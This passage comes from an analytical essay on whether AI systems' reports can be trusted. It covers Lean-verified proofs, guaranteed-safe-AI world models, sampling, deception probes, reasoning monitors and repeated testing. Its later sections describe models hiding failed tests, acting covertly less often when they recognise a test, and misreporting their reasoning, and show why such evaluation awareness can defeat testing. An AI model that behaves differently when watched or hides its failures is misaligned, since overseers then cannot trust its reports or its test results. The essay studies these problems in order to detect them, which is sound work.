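Some philosophers would say that these models give no testimony. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Cappelen and Dever, and Freiman and Miller, among those who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as people do. If testimony requires a speaker with such intentions, a model's output is more like a thermometer reading. It can still be good evidence, but we should judge it by the model's accuracy rather than its sincerity.

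Petruzella argues that most users already treat these systems as informants. They dispute what a chatbot says, accept its corrections and become annoyed when it is evasive. This does not show that they are right to treat it that way, since people also plead with cars that won't start. Petruzella replies that people who rely on a system's statements for their beliefs and decisions need a good reason to dismiss one class of those statements without examining them. On this view, they should assess the statements fairly but need not believe them.

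Adjusting an AI system to win approval is a problem even if its output is not testimony. If a factory adjusted every thermometer until customers liked the reading, the thermometers would tend to show what customers expected. A buyer would need to know this even if he was sure thermometers have no intentions.

A defender of default trust could extend Burge's principle to AI, but would have to treat the system as a rational source or find another reason to presume that its answers are true. Even then, the system's known failures would often defeat that presumption. For example, a user who has just told a model which answer he wants has a specific reason to doubt its agreement, though he may have no reason to doubt its translation of a menu.

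Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that a system must earn deference by demonstrating reliability. He prefers to treat a more reliable system's verdict as one weighty reason among others, rather than as a replacement for the user's own reasons. Marchal and colleagues also ask for demonstrated competence, and want users to be able to find out when a system is wrong.

Suppose a diagnostic system is right 95 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the system is right are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or 4.75 to 1. The doctor should still side with the system, but with about 83 per cent confidence instead of 95. If she replaced her judgement with the system's, she would lose the warning that her disagreement provides.

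Lange says users should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system in four situations: when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has evidence the system probably did not take into account. For example, a doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, a change not yet in the records the system used.

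These conditions are sensible, but they make it harder to base future trust on a past record with an AI than with a person. A friend who has been honest for ten years will be the same person tomorrow, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable about its own actions, so one model's good record is limited evidence about the next. Even a single model's record covers only the kinds of question that people have been able to check. The owner of the vault could follow Lange's rule by believing the reporter about thieves who appear on camera and sending a jeweller to examine the diamond.

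## Whether an AI system's honesty can be proved or only made probable

The owner of the vault can rely on a jeweller who examines the diamond, whatever the AI system reports about it. Similarly, a computer program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, using fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so readers can judge whether the theorem is true without considering the author's honesty.

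A checked proof comes close to the demonstration that Malebranche demanded. Readers still have to trust the checking program and the computer that runs it, but they can run the check again on another machine. An author can also cheat in Lean by using the keyword "sorry", which is meant for skipping a step and coming back to it later, or by adding an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to establish. Readers should search the file for both, and a search will find them.

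### Mathematics that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts.

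Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In the Infobae article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean, which are the majority.

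Once a computer has checked a proof, however long, readers can know that the result holds without reading the proof. An OpenAI model had earlier settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about distances between points, in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

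Somebody needs to read the theorem's statement, since Lean checks only what the author wrote. A careless or dishonest author could state a theorem about every whole number both greater than 10 and less than 5. There are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a proof that all of them are prime, or that none are. In a real case the contradiction could be hidden several definitions deep, and finding it would take someone who knew the subject.

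### When the formal proof and the paper differ

Most mathematicians learn from the written paper, and a Lean proof may not vouch for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to put the argument into Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. The chatbot produced a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

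They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published Lean code with the paper. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

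Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can translate mathematical prose into Lean without ever changing its meaning. They show that resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. A mathematician can still compare one paper with its code, but she has to make the comparison herself or trust someone who has.

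OpenAI seems to accept that readers of a paper need more than Lean code. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of some earlier results that also had Lean proofs. Readers of a checked theorem don't need this assurance, but it has some value for people relying on the prose.

### Claims about the world that come with a proof

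The manuscripts also came with claims about how they were produced, which Lean cannot check because the theorems would be equally true if those claims were false. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, because they were so specific.

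Whether a result is new is also a question about the world. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. Bloom had marked them "open" only because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. A Lean proof of all ten would not have exposed the mistake, which Bloom caught because he knew what his own label meant.

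News reports can also overstate endorsements. Engadget describes the October results as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its involvement did not validate the results.

Later that month OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Outsiders cannot check the result, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee has said it would first like to be convinced that the proof is correct. For now, everyone else has only testimony, so the usual questions about a witness's competence and motives apply.

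A proof about the world needs premises about the world. Someone could prove in Lean that the diamond is in the vault, given that it was there at noon and that nothing has left the vault since. The proof would be valid even if a thief had taken the diamond at one o'clock. To rely on the conclusion, the owner has to know that nothing has left the vault, and she can learn that only by looking or from a report. Malebranche made much the same point when he argued that the idea of matter is no evidence that any matter exists.

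### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and others hoped to get round this by including a model of the world in the proof. Their plan, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

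Suppose an AI controller fills a 1,000-litre tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, water flows in at no more than 10 litres a minute and the valve closes within two minutes. If the controller always starts closing the valve at 970 litres, at most 20 more litres can enter, so the tank never holds more than 990. Showing this doesn't require knowing what the controller was trained to want or whether it would describe its plans honestly.

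In this approach, engineers prove that an AI system's actions are safe even if the system is dishonest. The best argument for it is that they don't have to prove the system honest, which would require a mathematical definition of honesty and a way to read what the system has represented. Mathematicians can similarly accept a proof checked in Lean without trusting its author.

But suppose a pipe bursts and water enters at 50 litres a minute. Up to 100 litres can enter while the valve closes, bringing the total to as much as 1,070 litres, and the tank overflows. The proof contained no mistake, but the world model it relied on was wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For the tank, engineers could assume a faster flow and close the valve sooner. It is much harder to list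 every relevant effect of an AI system's advice to a government, or to define mathematically which outcomes would count as harm.

Uncertainty about the model also limits the guarantee. If the proof limits the chance of failure to 1 in a million when the model is right, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong, the engineers can promise only that the overall chance of failure is no more than about 1 in 100. To improve on that, they need better evidence about pipes, because a more rigorous proof will not help. They can reach moral certainty at best, but this is still better than a general feeling that the system seems safe, because the calculation shows exactly which assumptions it depends on.

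*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee given specified assumptions, and recommends more work on it. But it concludes that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the main attempt to build such guarantees, in a programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA initially planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The programme aimed for numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

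The programme has since changed direction. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, the programme's leadership said it had abandoned the selection for the machine-learning part and widened the part that builds mathematical tools. The tools were originally for controlling physical machinery, but will now also serve to verify software and hardware and to make groups of AI agents auditable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents could produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives cybersecurity as the first main application, attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, and reports that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

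Proofs are well suited to software. A programmer can state a requirement exactly, such as that a program must never read another program's memory, and the program's behaviour follows from its code as long as the hardware works. Even if untrustworthy AI agents wrote the program, people could rely on it to meet the requirement, provided that somebody checked the specification and the proof. But proofs still can't cover most of what people ask AI systems about, from medicine to the news.

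### Checking a sample

When nobody can prove a report, people can check a sample of reports and estimate how reliable the rest are. How they choose the sample matters as much as its size.

Suppose a mathematician draws 30 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and finds them all correct. If a tenth of the manuscripts were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. So she has good evidence that fewer than a tenth are wrong. This holds even if OpenAI or its model were deceptive, because she picked the sample after the manuscripts were public, so nobody could have corrected just those 30 beforehand.

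The checks so far do not support an estimate like this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. But he did not choose the manuscripts at random or report how many were correct. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up about 2.4 per cent of the collection, which is a minimum for the share that needed correcting, since readers may find more problems.

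Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it tried. The failures would help people judge the next claim, though they would not show whether any published proof is correct. Similarly, an investor learns much less about a fund manager from his ten best trades than from all his trades.

Human checkers are already struggling to keep up. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said that just going through the roughly 40-page list of summaries was overwhelming. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete, and they propose technical systems that record where information came from. These records would make sampling less work, because a checker could go straight to the source of a claim.

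### Reading honesty from inside a system

A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes an answer. Researchers can record the activations for answers they have labelled honest or dishonest, and use them to train a probe, a simple program meant to tell the two kinds of answer apart. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights until dishonest answers tend to score higher. The researchers then choose a score above which the probe flags an answer.

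A probe might flag a false answer that no user could check, which would partly solve the problem of the guarded diamond. But as with the medical test for a rare disease, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest, and the probe catches 95 per cent of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 dishonest ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so fewer than 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. It can still be useful, because a person has to investigate only 1,094 answers instead of 100,000, and only about 1 in 20,000 of the rest is dishonest.

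All this depends on the 95 per cent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers would need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they do not have enough. According to the paper, the proposed workarounds seem valuable but not sufficient on their own.

The easiest way to get dishonest answers from a model is to tell it to lie. But the model is then following instructions, so a probe trained on its answers may learn to detect role-playing rather than dishonesty. Researchers could use false answers that models gave without being told to lie, but they would have to know why each answer was false, because labelling mistakes as lies would teach the probe to flag ignorance.

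The remaining option is to build a deceptive system on purpose. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that researchers must do this to develop detection methods, just as people must study a virus to develop a treatment for it. They propose four levels of precautions, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. At the upper two levels, anyone who builds a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and counter it.

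When Starace and colleagues applied their scheme to eight cases, the more realistic deceptions tended to fall into the higher risk levels. This is awkward for researchers because the most realistic deceivers are also the best test of a detector. A probe that works on a safe imitation may not work on a system that became deceptive in some other way. The biological comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody has a confirmed sample of the AI deception that a detector is supposed to catch in future, whereas a laboratory can confirm that its sample contains the virus making people ill.

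Probes are still useful. If several probes trained on different kinds of dishonesty all flag the same answer, it would be foolish to ignore them. If none of them flags it, that is weaker evidence that the answer is honest, because they may all miss the same kind of dishonesty.

### Reading a system's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it or have another program read it. A plan in that reasoning to hide a failed test from the user is strong evidence of dishonesty, because an honest system would have little reason to write it. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty. It may leave out something that affected the answer, and if developers reward reasoning for looking innocent, they may change the reasoning without changing what the system does. A system's account of itself may also not record how it reached its answer,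 as with the model that named different secret numbers in identical games.

Readers outside a company may have even less to go on. OpenAI released its October manuscripts with abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These summaries may help a mathematician understand a proof, but someone looking for signs of dishonesty would want to know what was left out.

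Developers regard this kind of evidence as useful but insecure. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, relied on it in their 2025 research on covert actions, but cautioned that they would be less able to do so as models' reasoning moved further from standard English.

### When a system recognises the test

Unlike a published manuscript, an AI system may change its behavior while it is being checked. In the 2025 research, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the task might be a test, and there was evidence that recognizing this reduced covert actions, while not recognizing it increased them. Evaluation awareness may therefore account for some of the fall in o3's covert actions.

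An invented example shows how misleading a test score could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a task as a test, but does so in 10 per cent of other tasks. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, it will act covertly in 10 per cent of the remaining 4 per cent, or 0.4 per cent of all tests. In ordinary use the rate would be 10 per cent, which is 25 times as high. Another model that acted covertly in 0.4 per cent of all tasks, whether or not they were tests, would get the same score.

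A model may behave more carefully in tests without planning to deceive the testers. A driver slows down near a speed camera partly because the camera reminds him of the limit. Similarly, a model trained on many tests may have learned to behave carefully when a situation looks like a test. Its users would have a problem whether or not it planned to deceive, because the test measures how it behaves under conditions that rarely hold when they use it.

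Testers can try to make tests look more like real work, replay tasks that real users set, or examine records of work the system has already done. Such records are the most like the published manuscripts, since the system can no longer change how it behaved. But the system may have been careful because it expected someone to inspect its work, and the records will not settle the question if nobody can tell whether the work was good.

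### How much a second test adds

The value of repeating a test depends on why dishonest systems pass it. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems of a certain kind are dishonest, and that 20 per cent of dishonest systems and 99 per cent of honest ones pass a test. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 of the 500 dishonest ones and 9,405 of the 9,500 honest ones would pass the first time. A system that has passed once therefore has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being dishonest.

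If the second test is independent of the first, a dishonest system that passed the first still has only a 20 per cent chance of passing the second. Only 20 dishonest systems then remain, and the probability that a system that passed both tests is dishonest falls to about 0.2 per cent. Assuming independence would be reasonable if the tests covered quite different situations and passing was mostly luck.

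But a dishonest system may have passed the first test because of some lasting feature, such as being dishonest only about money when neither test mentions money. If 95 per cent of the dishonest systems that passed the first test also pass the second, 95 of them remain and the probability of dishonesty is still about 1.0 per cent, so the second test adds almost no evidence.

In the worst case, dishonest systems recognise the test and pass it 99 per cent of the time, just as honest ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 5 per cent however many times the testers repeat it.

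| How dishonest systems behave | Dishonest systems left | Honest systems left | Probability of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 20% pass the first test | 100 | 9,405 | about 1.1% |
| 20% of those pass an independent second test | 20 | 9,311 | about 0.2% |
| Instead, 95% of those pass the second test | 95 | 9,311 | about 1.0% |
| They recognise the test, and 99% pass it once | 495 | 9,405 | 5% |

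In practice, testers will not know which of these cases they are in. Suppose that 50 of 500 dishonest systems recognise every test and pass as often as the 9,500 honest ones, while the other 450 have an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each test. A long series of tests will eliminate nearly all of the 450, but it will eliminate the 50 only as fast as it eliminates honest systems. However many of these tests a system passes, the probability that it is dishonest cannot fall below 50 in 9,550, or about 0.5 per cent. Evidence that few systems can recognise the tests would lower that limit.

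Huemer's calculation about deceivers worked in much the same way, except that testers can sometimes find out how many systems recognise their tests. They can look for signs of recognition in systems' reasoning, or compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in tasks it cannot tell apart from real use, but nobody can do either with Descartes's evil spirit.

### What would change a reader's mind

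Suppose a sceptical reader thinks a system is as likely to be dishonest as not, while a trusting reader puts the probability of dishonesty at 1 per cent. If both accept that the tests are independent and have the pass rates above, a few passes will bring them close to agreement. One pass lowers the sceptic's estimate from 50 per cent to about 17, a second to about 4, and a third to less than 1.

The trusting reader learns little from a pass, which lowers her probability that the system is dishonest from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A single failure raises it from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, because dishonest systems fail this test 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 1 per cent. If she trusts the system by default, the failure is a defeater for that trust. A log showing that the system never ran a check it claimed to have run would have a similar effect, if she could rule out an innocent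 mistake.

A sceptic who believes that a dishonest system would recognise the tests can reasonably remain unconvinced by more passes, because on his assumption a dishonest system is as likely to pass as an honest one. He might be persuaded by a random sample of old work that the system had no reason to expect anyone to examine, or by predictions that came true when false ones would have served the system better. If the claim is a theorem, he can read the formal statement and check the proof in Lean himself.

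A sceptic will be hardest to persuade about claims that nobody can check, such as an AI system's account of why it gave some piece of advice. A trusting reader may keep believing these because the system has been right about claims that people could check. The sceptic will answer that a deceptive system would also get those right. To make progress, they would have to look at how the developers trained the system, what that training rewarded, and whether anyone has caught similar systems misreporting their reasons.
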